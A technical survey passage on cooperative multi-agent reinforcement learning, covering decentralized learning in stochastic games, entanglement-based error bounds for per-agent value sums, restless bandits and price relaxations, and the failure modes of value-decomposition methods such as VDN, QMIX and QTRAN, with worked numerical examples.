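In Sayin's algorithm, agents play episodes of fixed length and learn policies that depend on the state and the step within the episode. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) has agents estimate a joint Q and revise their actions in each state by softmax against the others' latest actions in that state. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) has each agent improve its own policy from a single continuing run of the game, without signals or a common schedule. In *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026),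 each agent fits a simple model to the signals it receives from the environment, computes Q-values from the model and chooses actions by softmax.

| Result | Transitions | Rewards | An agent observes | Where play ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin | independent | a sum over local states, with one-step games equivalent to zero-sum or potential games | joint state, own payoff | near an equilibrium |
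| Donmez and colleagues | any | the same for all agents | state, reward, everyone's actions | near the team optimum |
| Etesami | independent | any | own state, own payoff | approximate coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Hamed and colleagues | nearly unaffected by actions | depend on own state, action and signal | own state, signal | softmax policies that fit each agent's model |

None of the four requires the joint Q to be additive across the agents' actions. Sayin's additive-reward product games come closest. In these games, agent i's reward is rᵢ₁(s₁, a) + … + rᵢₙ(sₙ, a), so each term depends on one local state but possibly on everyone's actions. If every robot has only one local state, any one-step game fits this form, including the corridor game, in which the robots' actions interact. Because this additivity rules out interactions only between local states, Sayin needs the further condition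 on the one-step games to handle interactions between actions. Rewards that are also additive in the actions meet that condition, because separable games are potential games.

Sayin's algorithm builds on Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning (2005), which already included the frequency adjustment. An agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or see the others' actions or rewards. The remaining error comes from the randomness of softmax and from the fixed episode length, and the second part shrinks as episodes get longer. With more than two agents, the proof requires rewards that are sums over pairs of agents.

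A separate line of research studies games with independent transitions and arbitrary rewards. As Etesami recounts, Qiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that two players with opposed interests can keep their regret low if each knows the other's past strategies. Etesami's 2024 algorithms covered any number of players but required known transition probabilities and synchronised episodes. Qin and Etesami removed the need for known transition probabilities the same year, but still needed a signal to end each episode. The 2026 version needs neither the probabilities nor the signal. It describes a policy by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each local state playing each action. Because the transitions are independent, the joint shares are products of the agents' shares, and each agent's long-run average reward is linear in its own shares.

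For arbitrary rewards, Etesami proves that the average regret after T steps falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, which gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound depends on the sizes of the agents' own state and action sets and on how long each agent takes to visit them, so it avoids the exponential growth of the joint state space. Learners can't be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium in general, because even computing an approximate one with stationary policies is PPAD-hard, which means researchers know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

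If the rewards are also a sum of per-agent parts, each agent's regret measures how far it falls short of the optimal policy for its own one-agent problem, so the regret bound implies that this shortfall vanishes whatever the others do. Etesami also proves that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium under variational stability, which roughly means that the agents' incentives always point towards the equilibrium. Per-agent rewards with a unique best policy for each agent satisfy this condition, because each agent's incentives don't depend on what the others do.

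The logit-Q dynamics of Donmez and colleagues solve a harder coordination problem. One randomly chosen agent at a time redraws its action by softmax while the others repeat their latest actions. If the joint Q is fixed, the long-run distribution of joint actions is the joint softmax, even if Q is not a sum. In the matching game, the agents would sometimes change sides together, which agents who draw independently can't do. Donmez and colleagues also allow each agent to revise independently with a fixed probability. The dynamics require every agent to see all the others' actions and learn a value for every joint action. If Q is a sum, the agents don't need to track each other's actions.

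Hamed and colleagues assume instead that actions have little influence on the environment's transitions. They compare the transition probabilities with a baseline in which actions don't matter. Their coupling value λ is the largest deviation of the environment from this baseline plus the number of agents times the largest deviation of any agent's own state. If λ is small enough, one round of softmax Q-updates brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. The proof assumes that each agent knows the exact long-run frequencies of its signals, so it doesn't cover learning from samples.

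Their λ also counts an agent's influence on its own state. If two robots in separate rooms each fully control their own position, λ is at least 2, because a robot that can choose between two positions must deviate by at least 1 from any baseline. The condition can therefore fail for robots that don't affect each other, even though ordinary Q-learning solves each robot's problem.

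## How large is the error when agents are only weakly coupled, and can it be measured?

A measure of coupling should be zero for two robots in separate rooms that each act on their own state, which Hamed and colleagues' λ is not. Chen and Peng propose one that is. The measure of Markov entanglement is the distance from M, the matrix of transition probabilities between joint state-action pairs under a fixed policy, to the nearest unentangled matrix, for which the split would be exact:

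E = min over unentangled P of d(M, P).

### Which distance to use

Chen and Peng build d on the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The simplest choice compares M and P row by row and keeps the worst row. But a row covers what every agent does next, while agent i's term needs only the probabilities of agent i's next pair. The agent-wise version compares just those, and the minimisation then simplifies to

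Eᵢ = min over Pᵢ of max over z of TV( M(zᵢ′ | z), Pᵢ(zᵢ′ | zᵢ) ).

So Eᵢ is the worst error in predicting agent i's next state and action from its current ones alone, using the best possible rule.

In the loading bay example, the robot with the more valuable parcels loads first, and a coin settles ties. A robot with parcels worth 3 loads at the next step with probability 1 if the other robot's parcels are worth 1, and ½ if they are worth 3. The best guess from its own state is ¾, which is off by ¼ either way. For a robot with parcels worth 1, the probability is ½ if the other's are worth 1 and 0 if they are worth 3, so the best guess is ¼, again off by ¼. Each robot's entanglement is therefore ¼. If a coin always decided who loads, the entanglement would be zero.

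With three or more agents, the agent-wise distance is also a better guide than the distance over whole rows to whether Q splits into per-agent terms. In the example where lamp 3 decides whether lamps 1 and 2 match, Q splits for every decomposable reward. All three agent-wise distances are zero there, but the distance over whole rows is not.

Both versions can also average over the rows, weighting each by how often the policy visits it, instead of taking the worst row. This choice determines which error the bound below controls.

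| Distance | What it compares | Error it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | all agents' next pairs, worst row | largest error over all joint states and actions |
| Agent-wise | one agent's next pair, worst row | the same |
| Weighted total variation | all agents' next pairs, average row | average error, with the same weights |
| Weighted agent-wise | one agent's next pair, average row | the same |

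### The bound and its factors

Suppose each agent learns its term from its own rewards, as if its own pairs formed a Markov chain. If the policy runs for long enough, the agent learns transition probabilities that average over whatever the others were doing. Call the resulting term Q̂ᵢ, and let Rᵢ be agent i's largest reward in absolute value. Chen and Peng prove that

error of Q̂₁ + … + Q̂ₙ ≤ 4γ (E₁R₁ + … + EₙRₙ) / (1 − γ)².

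An error of Eᵢ in the probabilities of the next pair changes the expected future value by at most 2Eᵢ times the largest possible value, Rᵢ/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and the discount weights of those steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the total is at most 2γEᵢRᵢ/(1 − γ)². This bound enters the proof twice, once for replacing M with the nearest unentangled matrix and once because what the agent learns can differ from that matrix by another Eᵢ.

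The bound quickly becomes useless as γ approaches 1. Agent i's true part of Q and its learned term are each at most Rᵢ/(1 − γ) in size, so the error is at most 2(R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(1 − γ). If all agents are equally entangled, the bound is tighter than this limit only when E is below (1 − γ)/(2γ).

| Discount factor | Multiplier 4γ/(1 − γ)² | Bound is informative if E is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
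| 0.9 | 360 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 0.005 |

At the loading bay, with γ = 0.9, E = ¼ and R = 3 for both robots, the bound is 540, although no Q-value exceeds 30. If the four combinations of parcels are equally common, the largest actual error is 12.9. It occurs when both robots have parcels worth 3. The Q-value is then 30, but the learned terms add up to 42.9, because each robot's term is computed as if that robot had the bay more than 70% of the time.

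The square in the denominator reflects how the error can actually grow with the horizon. Suppose robot 1 earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good. The risk is 1% per step if robot 2's heater is on and zero if it is off, and the heater setting never changes. With γ = 0.9, the value of a working robot 1 is 9.17 with the heater on and 10 with it off. If robot 1 has learned the average risk of 0.5%, it estimates 9.57 and is off by about 0.4 in either case. With γ = 0.99 the largest error is 33, so a tenfold longer horizon makes the error 77 times as large. Here E₁ is 0.005, and the bound gives 1.8 and 198, about four and six times the true errors.

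A team may also see only a total reward that is not a sum of per-agent rewards. In that case, Chen and Peng have the agents fit the closest such sum, which adds the average fitting error divided by 1 − γ to the bound. If two robots faced the corridor game at every step and chose all four joint actions equally often, the best sum would be off by 2 on average, adding 20 to the bound at γ = 0.9.

### Agents that share a budget

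In many practical problems, the agents' states evolve independently, and the agents are linked only by a limit on their joint actions. *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Adelman and Mersereau, 2008) studies this class. Chen and Peng show that the calculation doesn't need the transition probabilities in this case. Eᵢ is at most the average distance between agent i's action probabilities in the joint state and those of the best rule that uses only sᵢ.

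The standard example is the restless bandit, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. A controller can activate only M of N agents, or "arms", at each step. Each arm earns rewards and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on whether it is active. The arms are called restless because idle ones change state too. Adelman and Mersereau's *Electronic Companion* (2008) notes that the classic multi-armed bandit is the special case in which idle arms stay put and the controller can activate only one arm at each step. A health service that can phone only some of its patients each day faces this kind of problem.

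Controllers commonly use an index policy, which ranks the local states and activates arms in order of rank until the budget runs out. Ties go to arms at random. For identical arms under an index policy, Chen and Peng prove that, if two conditions hold, there is a constant C that doesn't depend on N with

Eᵢ ≤ C/√N.

With N agents, the bound on the average error then grows as √N. The joint Q typically grows in proportion to N, so the bound shrinks relative to Q as N increases.

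An arm's chance of activation depends on the other arms only through the share of arms in each state. In a large population of N arms, the arms' independent random moves shift these shares by only an amount of order 1/√N at each step, so treating them as constant gives an error of about that size.

The first condition ensures that such shifts die out. The population's expected path must converge to the same set of shares from every starting point, at a uniform speed. Robots whose parcels never change in value violate this condition, because the share of robots with good parcels never changes. The second condition is that, at those shares, the budget runs out partway through a group of arms in the same state, so that a small shift in the shares changes the activation probabilities smoothly.

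Chen and Peng offer the theorem as an explanation for the success of per-driver values in dispatching at the ride-hailing firms DiDi and Lyft. The explanation is suggestive, but the theorem covers only identical agents with two actions, and real drivers serve particular orders in particular places.

### The simulation and the estimator

Chen and Peng test the theory on a benchmark with up to 1,800 arms. Each arm is in one of four states, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle. At each step, an active arm moves up one state with probability ½, and an idle arm moves down one with probability ½. An arm earns a reward of −1 in state 0, 0 in states 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. The controller activates a fifth of the arms at each step, giving priority to those in state 2, then 1, 0 and 3. The discount factor is 0.5.

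The theory predicts that the shares of arms in the four states settle at 15%, 15%, 35% and 35%, so the whole budget goes to arms in state 2. Each of those arms is active with probability 0.2/0.35 = 4/7. The share in state 2 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.48/√N, which makes the entanglement about 0.22/√N, or 0.005 for N = 1,800 arms. The error bound is then 74, about 10% of the average Q-value of 720.

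In Chen and Peng's simulation with N arms, the estimated entanglement fell as 1/√N, the average error grew as √N, and the relative error never exceeded 3%. They ran the policy for 6N steps, discarded the first N, and let each arm learn from the remaining 5N. With 1,800 arms, each arm learned from 9,000 steps, in a system with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states. To get the true Q-values, they averaged 3N separate 30-step simulations from each of 50 test points.

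Thirty steps are enough because the discount factor γ is only 0.5, which is also the main limitation of the test. The bound depends on γ, although entanglement doesn't. At γ = 0.9, the same benchmark needs about 1,500 arms before the bound falls below the average Q-value, and at γ = 0.99 it needs about 185,000.

The procedure for estimating entanglement is simple:

1. Run the policy and record the joint states it visits.
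2. For each visited state, compute the probabilities of agent i's actions.
3. Find the rule based only on sᵢ that has the smallest average distance from those probabilities. That distance is the estimate.

Step 3 is a convex problem that separates by local state, and with two actions the solution is a median. With 900 arms, the estimate settled within 900 steps, while the learned Q-values took about 2,700. If the agents' transitions are also coupled, step 2 also requires the probabilities of agent i's next state, which the designer has to know or simulate.

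A low estimate guarantees a small average error for every decomposable reward of the given size, up to sampling noise. A high estimate does not imply a large error, because the measure ignores which rewards the agents receive. The two robots that push each other around but are rewarded only for their battery levels are entangled, yet their learned terms add up to exactly the right Q. The measure is also specific to one policy, so a team that improves its policy has to estimate it again.

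### Putting a price on the budget

An older method from operations research gets a sum by changing the problem. Instead of enforcing the budget b, it charges each agent a price λ for every unit it uses and pays the team λb at each step. With the price fixed, nothing links the agents any more, and the best achievable value is

V^λ(s) = λb/(1 − γ) + V₁^λ(s₁) + … + Vₙ^λ(sₙ),

where Vᵢ^λ solves agent i's own problem with the charges deducted from its rewards. Adelman and Mersereau's proof follows the same lines as the one for robots in separate rooms.

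For any λ ≥ 0, this sum is at least as large as the true optimal value. When a plan stays within the budget, the charges subtracted never exceed the amount added back, so the plan's total is at least as high as before. The quantity differs from the one in Chen and Peng's bound, which concerns the value of a given policy. Computing it requires knowing the transition probabilities.

At the loading bay, a robot facing the price λ loads whenever its parcels are worth more than λ. The values for γ = 0.9 are as follows.

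| Parcel values | True optimum | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1, 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3, 3 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

If the four combinations of parcels are equally likely, every price from 1 to 3 gives an average of 30, against a true average of 25. No other sum that never falls below the optimum has a lower average, because a sum's values at (1, 1) and (3, 3) add up to the same total as its values at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and that total must be at least 60.

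The relative error shrinks if many robots share one large budget. With N robots and N/2 loading places, the price method overestimates by about 4√N on average, while the optimum is close to 15N. For 100 robots, the overestimate is about 40 and the optimum about 1,460. But if the same 100 robots worked in pairs at 50 separate bays, the overestimate would be 50 × 5 = 250, and it would grow in proportion to the number of robots.

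Chen and Peng credit Adelman and Mersereau with showing that the error of the price method can be arbitrarily large in weakly coupled problems. According to *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals* (Zhang, 2022), the price method's upper bound can exceed the best additive bound by an amount that grows linearly with the number of subproblems, although Adelman and Mersereau found that this gap was typically small in their experiments. Zhang proves that under mild conditions the gap stays below a constant, however many subproblems there are, and that it is zero for a class of problems that includes restless bandits. The best additive bound is much harder to compute, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of subproblems.

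"Best" here means best on average over starting states, so the price method can still be closer to the true value in a particular state. In a two-agent example from Adelman and Mersereau's companion, the best additive bound averages 1 and the price method's averages 1.24. But in one of the four states, where the true value is 0, the additive bound is 1 and the price method's is 0.6.

Many index policies also come from prices. Whittle's index for a state is the price at which activating an arm in that state is worth the same as leaving it idle. At the loading bay, the index is the value of the robot's parcels, so the policy serves the most valuable parcels first.

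### Terms that cover a neighbourhood

If agents affect only their neighbours, one can keep the interactions and let each term cover a few agents instead of one. Take Zohar and colleagues' local dynamics, with local policies and a decomposable reward whose parts lie between 0 and 1. Influence then travels at most one link per step. If agent j is d links away from agent i, its current action can't change agent i's state until step d + 1, so it changes agent i's part of the joint Q by at most

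γ^(d+1) / (1 − γ).

Discounting alone makes influence fade slowly with distance. In the row of three lamps that need their neighbour to stay on, robot 3 is two links from the lamp that earns the reward, and its action can change the value by 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is exactly the limit. A term that covers every agent within k links of agent i has an error of at most γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ). To reduce this error to 1% of the largest possible value, k must be 43 at γ = 0.9 and 6 at γ = 0.5.

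Zohar and colleagues' algorithm, LOMAQ, takes its assumption about rewards from Qu and colleagues' 2020 actor-critic method for agents on a network. LOMAQ learns a separate part of the joint Q for each group of agents and trains it on that group's own rewards. Each group's neural network receives only the utilities of the group's members and their direct neighbours, and combines them monotonically. Each agent then maximises its own utility, as in QMIX.

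LOMAQ was tested with 15 agents on two tasks. In one, springs connect neighbouring carts, each balancing a pole, and the team earns 1 for every upright pole. In the other, agents that can move only within their own regions try to cover landmarks. LOMAQ learned faster and ended with higher returns than every method it was compared with. Independent Q-learners with local rewards also learned quickly but settled on a worse solution, since each ignored its effect on its neighbours. These results support training on local rewards, but they don't measure how much of the value depends on agents beyond direct neighbours.

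A second version of LOMAQ, which has to learn the local rewards from the team's total, reached the same performance slightly later. Zohar and colleagues also give an example where such a split fails. Two agents share a reward of 1 if at least one of them is on a landmark. A sum of per-agent rewards wrongly predicted 2 when both were there, and adding a term for the pair corrected the total. With a small penalty on the pair term, the per-agent rewards stayed informative and the pair term captured only the overlap.

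### Terms that share a signal

The price table suggests another weaker form of the split. No single price is right in all four states, but a price of 1 is right when both robots have poor parcels and a price of 3 when both have good ones. If every agent could see a suitable number computed from the joint state, the terms could be exact. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, call a joint Q consensus-separable if

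Q(s, a) = q₁(o₁, a₁, c) + … + qₙ(oₙ, aₙ, c), with c = f(s),

where oᵢ is agent i's own information and c is a short list of d numbers that all agents share. They present c as a learned counterpart of the price in a restless bandit or the population average in models of large crowds.

The loading bay where the better parcels go first fits this form with a single number, the value of the better parcels, because only that part of its joint Q combines the robots' states. In a restless bandit under an index policy, the shares of arms in each state are a sufficient signal for the joint actions that the policy takes, because what happens to one arm depends on the other arms only through these shares. The four-state benchmark needs three numbers, since the shares add up to 1. On this view, the √N result holds because the signal barely changes in a large population, so the agents lose little by ignoring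 it.

Chen and Peng have a related result for systems with an outside signal, such as the current order on a ride-hailing platform, provided the signal evolves independently of what the agents do. Each agent's term then depends on its own state and action and on the signal. The error bound has the same form as before, but with entanglement measured conditional on the signal.

For a general joint Q, Zhao and colleagues define ε as the smallest worst-case error of any consensus-separable approximation to the optimal Q. If each agent maximises its own term of the best approximation, the team's value falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof first shows that maximising each term separately maximises the sum when agents choose their actions freely, then applies a standard bound for policies that are greedy with respect to an approximate Q. The first step fails when agents share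 a budget. For example, if both robots at the bay have parcels worth 3, a common price makes both of them want to load or neither.

Zhao and colleagues also state that ε vanishes once the signal has enough dimensions, which isn't true in general. Since c depends on the state and not on the actions, the approximation is an ordinary per-agent sum for any fixed state. The signal can capture interactions between the agents' states, but not between their simultaneous actions. In their own motivating example, a one-step game, the reward is 100 if both agents choose B, 1 if both choose A, and −100 or 0 if they differ. The mixed difference is 201, so ε is at least 201/4, or about 50, regardless of the signal's dimension.

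The paper's algorithm, CMAT, avoids this problem because it never fits a Q-function of this form. It learns a policy in which every agent chooses its action using a shared vector computed from all the agents' observations. After a fine-tuning phase, it outperformed five other methods on StarCraft, robot-control and football tasks. The paper describes its theorems as results about what the network can represent, and no experiment measures ε.

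## What goes wrong when a sum is fitted to a problem that is not additive?

A per-agent sum is easy to learn and act on, so researchers use it on many problems where nobody has checked whether the joint Q is additive. If it isn't, training finds the sum closest to the data. The harm depends on which joint actions the data contain and whether the errors feed into later estimates.

### How a value-decomposition network learns

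In a VDN, each agent has its own neural network, which takes that agent's observations and produces one number per action. The networks of Sunehag and colleagues see a few squares around the agent and include a recurrent layer that serves as memory. For each recorded step, the program adds up the numbers for the actions the agents took and compares the total with the target

y = r + γ (max Q₁ + … + max Qₙ),

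where r is the team's reward and the maxima are taken at the next step. The squared difference between the total and y is the only training error. Every agent's term receives the same correction, so the networks can only work out who deserves what by seeing many combinations of actions. After training, each agent needs only its own network.

Sunehag and colleagues used a sum to avoid two failures. Agents that learn separately from the team's reward get credit for things a teammate did out of their sight. A single learner that controls everyone can end up with a "lazy" agent, a weak player that learns to do nothing because its experiments lower the team's score. In their game Fetch, two players carry objects to a drop-off point, and the team earns 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. After training, each player's term in the sum rose shortly before that player's own pick-ups and deliveries,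 although the reward did not show who had earned it. Fetch suits a sum because each delivery is mostly one player's work.

### The closest sum

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out which terms minimise the squared error. Suppose the agents chose their actions independently when they collected the data, every action had some chance of being played, and each agent can tell the state from what it observes. If all agents see the state directly, the best terms are

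Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y] + wᵢ(s).

The first average is over what the other agents did when agent i played aᵢ, and the second is over all joint actions in the data for that state. The wᵢ are arbitrary constants that sum to zero across agents.

We can check the formula by adding up the terms, which gives a fitted joint Q equal to the sum of the E[y | aᵢ] minus (n − 1) E[y]. If we average this over the other agents' actions, each of those n − 1 agents contributes E[y], which cancels the subtracted term and leaves E[y | aᵢ]. The errors therefore average to zero for every action of every agent, which is the condition for a least-squares fit.

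The formula also shows how a VDN assigns credit. An agent's action gets a high score if the team did better than usual when the agent played it. Wang and colleagues compare this with counterfactual difference rewards, which subtract the whole average E[y] from E[y | aᵢ]. The two scores rank an agent's actions identically, but a VDN subtracts only (n − 1)/n of the average, which keeps the total right on average. If every joint action is worth 1, each VDN term is 1/n and the terms add up to 1, whereas the counterfactual differences are all zero. This matters in Q-learning because the totals become part of the next round's targets.

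An action's score depends on what the partners did, so a good joint action can look bad if the partners rarely chose their actions in it.

### A game where the fit picks the wrong action

Son and colleagues show how fitting a sum can lead agents to the wrong actions, using the three-action game that FOP later failed on. The team earns 8 if both agents choose A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. If the data contain all nine joint actions equally often, A averages −5.33, B and C average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The closest sum values each joint action by adding the two actions' averages and subtracting the overall average. It therefore assigns 2 × (−5.33) + 4.44 = −6.22 when both agents choose A and 2 × (−4) + 4.44 = −3.56 when neither does. Greedy agents avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8.

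Son and colleagues trained a value decomposition network (VDN) for 20,000 steps on random actions. Its estimate for the best pair of actions was −5.42, lower than its highest estimate, −3.02, which was for a safe pair.

The choice changes if the agents play A often enough in the data. Let p be each agent's probability of playing A. Then A averages 20p − 12 and each safe action averages −12p, so A scores higher when p is above 0.375. Uniform data has p = 1/3, just below this threshold. The table compares uniform data with data from agents that already prefer one action and explore with ε = 0.1.

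| Data | Fit for A and A (true 8) | Fit if only one plays A (true −12) | Fit for B and B (true 0) | Greedy agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents mostly play B | −21.9 | −11.0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Uniform | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Agents mostly play A | 7.9 | −10.0 | −27.9 | 8 |

The fit is accurate for the joint action that the agents play most but can be very wrong elsewhere. In the last row, the error of 28 for two safe actions does no harm, because the agents still rank A first. In the first row, the fit values the safe pair correctly but does not rank the best pair first.

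Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a joint action a stable point if a fit that starts with it as the greedy choice ends with the same greedy choice. For a VDN with ε-greedy agents in this game, both choosing A is stable at any exploration rate below about 0.94. Both choosing a safe action is stable at every rate, because agents that prefer B or C play A at most a third of the time. The outcome therefore depends on where the team starts.

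Another experiment by Son and colleagues shows that near-greedy data can help. Ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, and the reward peaks at a certain total, so the agents' choices interact strongly. When exploration faded over time, VDN reached the best outcome more slowly than QTRAN, but it did much worse when exploration was fully random.

In their predator-prey task, the start of training worked against the additive fit. The team earned 1 when at least two predators caught a prey together and received a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, VDN agents learned to run away from the prey. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar problem in the Climb Game. This game has three actions and a best payoff of 11,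 and one agent deviating alone from the best joint action can bring a penalty of 30. Their best VDN runs earned 6 per round, while learners that chose the joint action centrally consistently earned 11.

### Learning from recorded data

A learner that can't collect new data is limited to the joint actions in its records. If the targets are additive, for instance because rewards and transitions are additive in the actions, the fit has no bias and the records needn't cover every joint action. For three agents with four actions each, the values of 10 well-chosen joint actions determine the values of the other 54. One such choice is a reference joint action and the nine that differ from it in only one agent's action.

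A sum fitted to targets that are not additive is biased, but it may still choose the best joint action. When the agents acted independently in the data, the fitted gain from switching agent i's action is the average of its true gains against the others' recorded actions. The fit therefore ranks an action first if it is best whatever the others do. For example, Rashid and colleagues give a table with rows 0, 1 and 1, 8. With uniform data, the closest sum has rows −1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, 6.5. Every entry is off by 1.5, but the greedy choice is still the joint action worth 8.

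This protection can disappear if the recorded choices were correlated. Suppose a team gets a reward of 10 if robots 2 and 3 both press a button, and robot 1 can sound a horn, which only lowers the team's reward by 1. In the records, robots 2 and 3 each pressed half the time, independently of each other. Robot 1 sounded the horn 90% of the time when both pressed and 10% of the time otherwise. The closest sum has a horn term of +2.85 instead of −1. It has no term for robots 2 and 3 pressing together, and the horn usually sounded when they did, so part of their reward is credited to the horn. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If robot 1 had sounded the horn at random, the horn term would have been exactly −1.

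A biased sum can predict better than an unbiased table when data are scarce. For the three agents with four actions each, suppose N noisy payoffs are spread evenly over the 64 joint actions, with noise variance σ². The average squared error due to noise is 64σ²/N for a full table and 10σ²/N for a sum, so the sum is more accurate if its average squared bias is below 54σ²/N. With 1,000 samples and a noise standard deviation of 5, that threshold is a root-mean-square bias of about 1.2.

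### Values that grow without bound

The error from a bad fit stays fixed in a one-step game, but it can grow in a game with several steps because each round's fit is used to compute the next round's targets. Wang and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two agents, two actions each and two states. In the first state, the team earns nothing and can never leave. In the second, the team earns 1 if both agents play their first action and nothing otherwise. The team stays in the second state unless both agents play their second action, which moves it to the first. From the second state, the best policy is for both agents to play their first action forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ).

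Let V be the current estimate for the second state. The targets are 1 + γV if both play the first action, γV if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With uniform data, the closest sum gives the best joint action the value

new V = 0.75 + 1.25γV.

The correct update is 1 + γV, and the fit overshoots it whenever γV is above 1. A single deviation loses very little reward here, while a double deviation loses all future reward, and a sum can't represent that. The fit spreads the error over the four entries, which makes the best one too high. If 1.25γ is above 1, meaning γ is above 4/5, the overshoot grows every round. At γ = 0.9, an estimate that starts at 0 passes the true value of 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 2,160 after 50 rounds. Wang and colleagues also trained a VDN on this problem, and its values diverged too.

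Agents that act greedily on these values still play the first action, so the growing values don't change what they do in this small problem, but they could in a larger one. For example, if the team had to choose once between entering this state, which is worth 9, and taking a reward of 50, then after 50 rounds it would wrongly enter.

Near-greedy data largely cure the problem. If x is the probability that both agents play their second action in the data, the update becomes

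new V = (1 − x) + γ(1 + x)V.

With uniform data, x is ¼. With ε-greedy agents that prefer the first action, x is (ε/2)², which is tiny for small ε. The table shows what the estimate converges to.

| Exploration rate ε | γ = 0.9 (true value 10) | γ = 0.99 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 100.2 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 10.9 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | grows without bound |
| 1 (uniform) | grows without bound | grows without bound |

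An exploration rate that is harmless at one discount factor can be ruinous at another.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. If the optimal policy is unique, each agent explores with a small enough ε and the learner collects fresh data in every round, there is at least one fixed point whose greedy policy is optimal. Once the estimates enter a certain region around that point, the updates keep them there. The largest ε the proof allows shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will enter the region, and in the three-action game a learner that starts with the safe actions never does. The result is therefore weaker than the guarantee for decomposable games, where the fit is exact in every round and the guarantee holds from any starting point.

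Wang and colleagues tested whether the data matter in practice on nine maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit is an agent. They recorded everything a VDN did while it trained with ε-greedy exploration, then trained new learners on these records alone. A new VDN performed poorly, although another VDN had produced the data. QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent joint Qs that are not sums, did much better. The result is old and the benchmark has since been extended, but it fits the theory. The records mix policies from many stages of training, so the agents' choices are correlated even if they were independent at each stage. The comparison can't separate this effect from others, such as poor estimates for actions that rarely occur in the data.

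### Forms richer than a sum

Several methods drop the sum but keep its useful property that each agent can choose by its own term. They differ in how much of the IGM class (the joint Q-functions for which the agents' separate greedy choices are jointly best) they can represent.

QMIX keeps its combination monotonic by using a mixing network with non-negative weights. In the three-action game with uniform data, its best fit assigns −8, their average payoff, to each of the five joint actions that involve A, and the correct value of 0 to the other four. Son and colleagues' trained QMIX came very close, with −8.08 and about 0. Its agents also earn 0.

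QTRAN trains an unrestricted joint Q alongside a per-agent sum. The sum must equal the joint Q at the greedy joint action and be at least as large everywhere else, apart from a correction for what agents can't observe. It therefore no longer has to match the payoffs of the other joint actions. In Son and colleagues' results for the three-action game, the trained joint Q was 8.00 when both agents chose A, the best pair, and close to the true payoff elsewhere. The sum was also 8.00 for that pair, but about 6.1 when only agent 1 chose A and close to 0 when both chose safe actions. Both functions were highest when both agents chose A, so the agents did.

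QPLEX and QFIX build the IGM property into the network. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the whole class to one formula,

Q(a) = b + w(a) × f(u₁, …, uₙ),

with the observation history left out. Here uᵢ is how far agent i's chosen action falls short of its own best one, so it is zero or negative. The function f is zero if all the uᵢ are zero and negative otherwise, and w(a) is any positive weight. For the three-action game, let b = 8, let uᵢ be 0 for A and −1 for B or C, and let f be the sum. A weight of 20 if only one agent plays A gives 8 − 20 = −12, and a weight of 4 if neither does gives 8 − 4 × 2 = 0. The formula reproduces all nine payoffs. In their experiments on StarCraft and on the cooking game Overcooked, a thin layer of this kind improved VDN and QMIX, and QFIX trained more stably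 than QPLEX with a smaller mixing network.

Even the full IGM class leaves out some games. In the XOR game, two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same. This is the matching game with one agent's actions relabelled, so the closest sum is again ½ for every pair. The XOR game's two best joint actions rule out IGM, as in the corridor game. A method from the IGM class can still approximate the payoffs as closely as we like by rating one mismatched pair slightly below the other, so that the agents settle on the higher-rated pair.

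Wang and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration with the full IGM class converges to the optimal values from any data that cover all joint actions, because the class can match every round's targets exactly. When several joint actions tie for best, as in the XOR game, a rule has to pick one of them. Each fit also has to reach the global minimum of its loss, and Tao and colleagues argue that gradient training often doesn't. QPLEX has stable points at suboptimal actions, so a learner that starts with a poor greedy action can stay there. They also present a game in which the best joint action is not a stable point for WQMIX, which gives less weight to joint actions that look inferior. ResQ, which adds a non-positive correction to a monotonic function, is stable only at the best joint action, but training can move away from that action after finding it.

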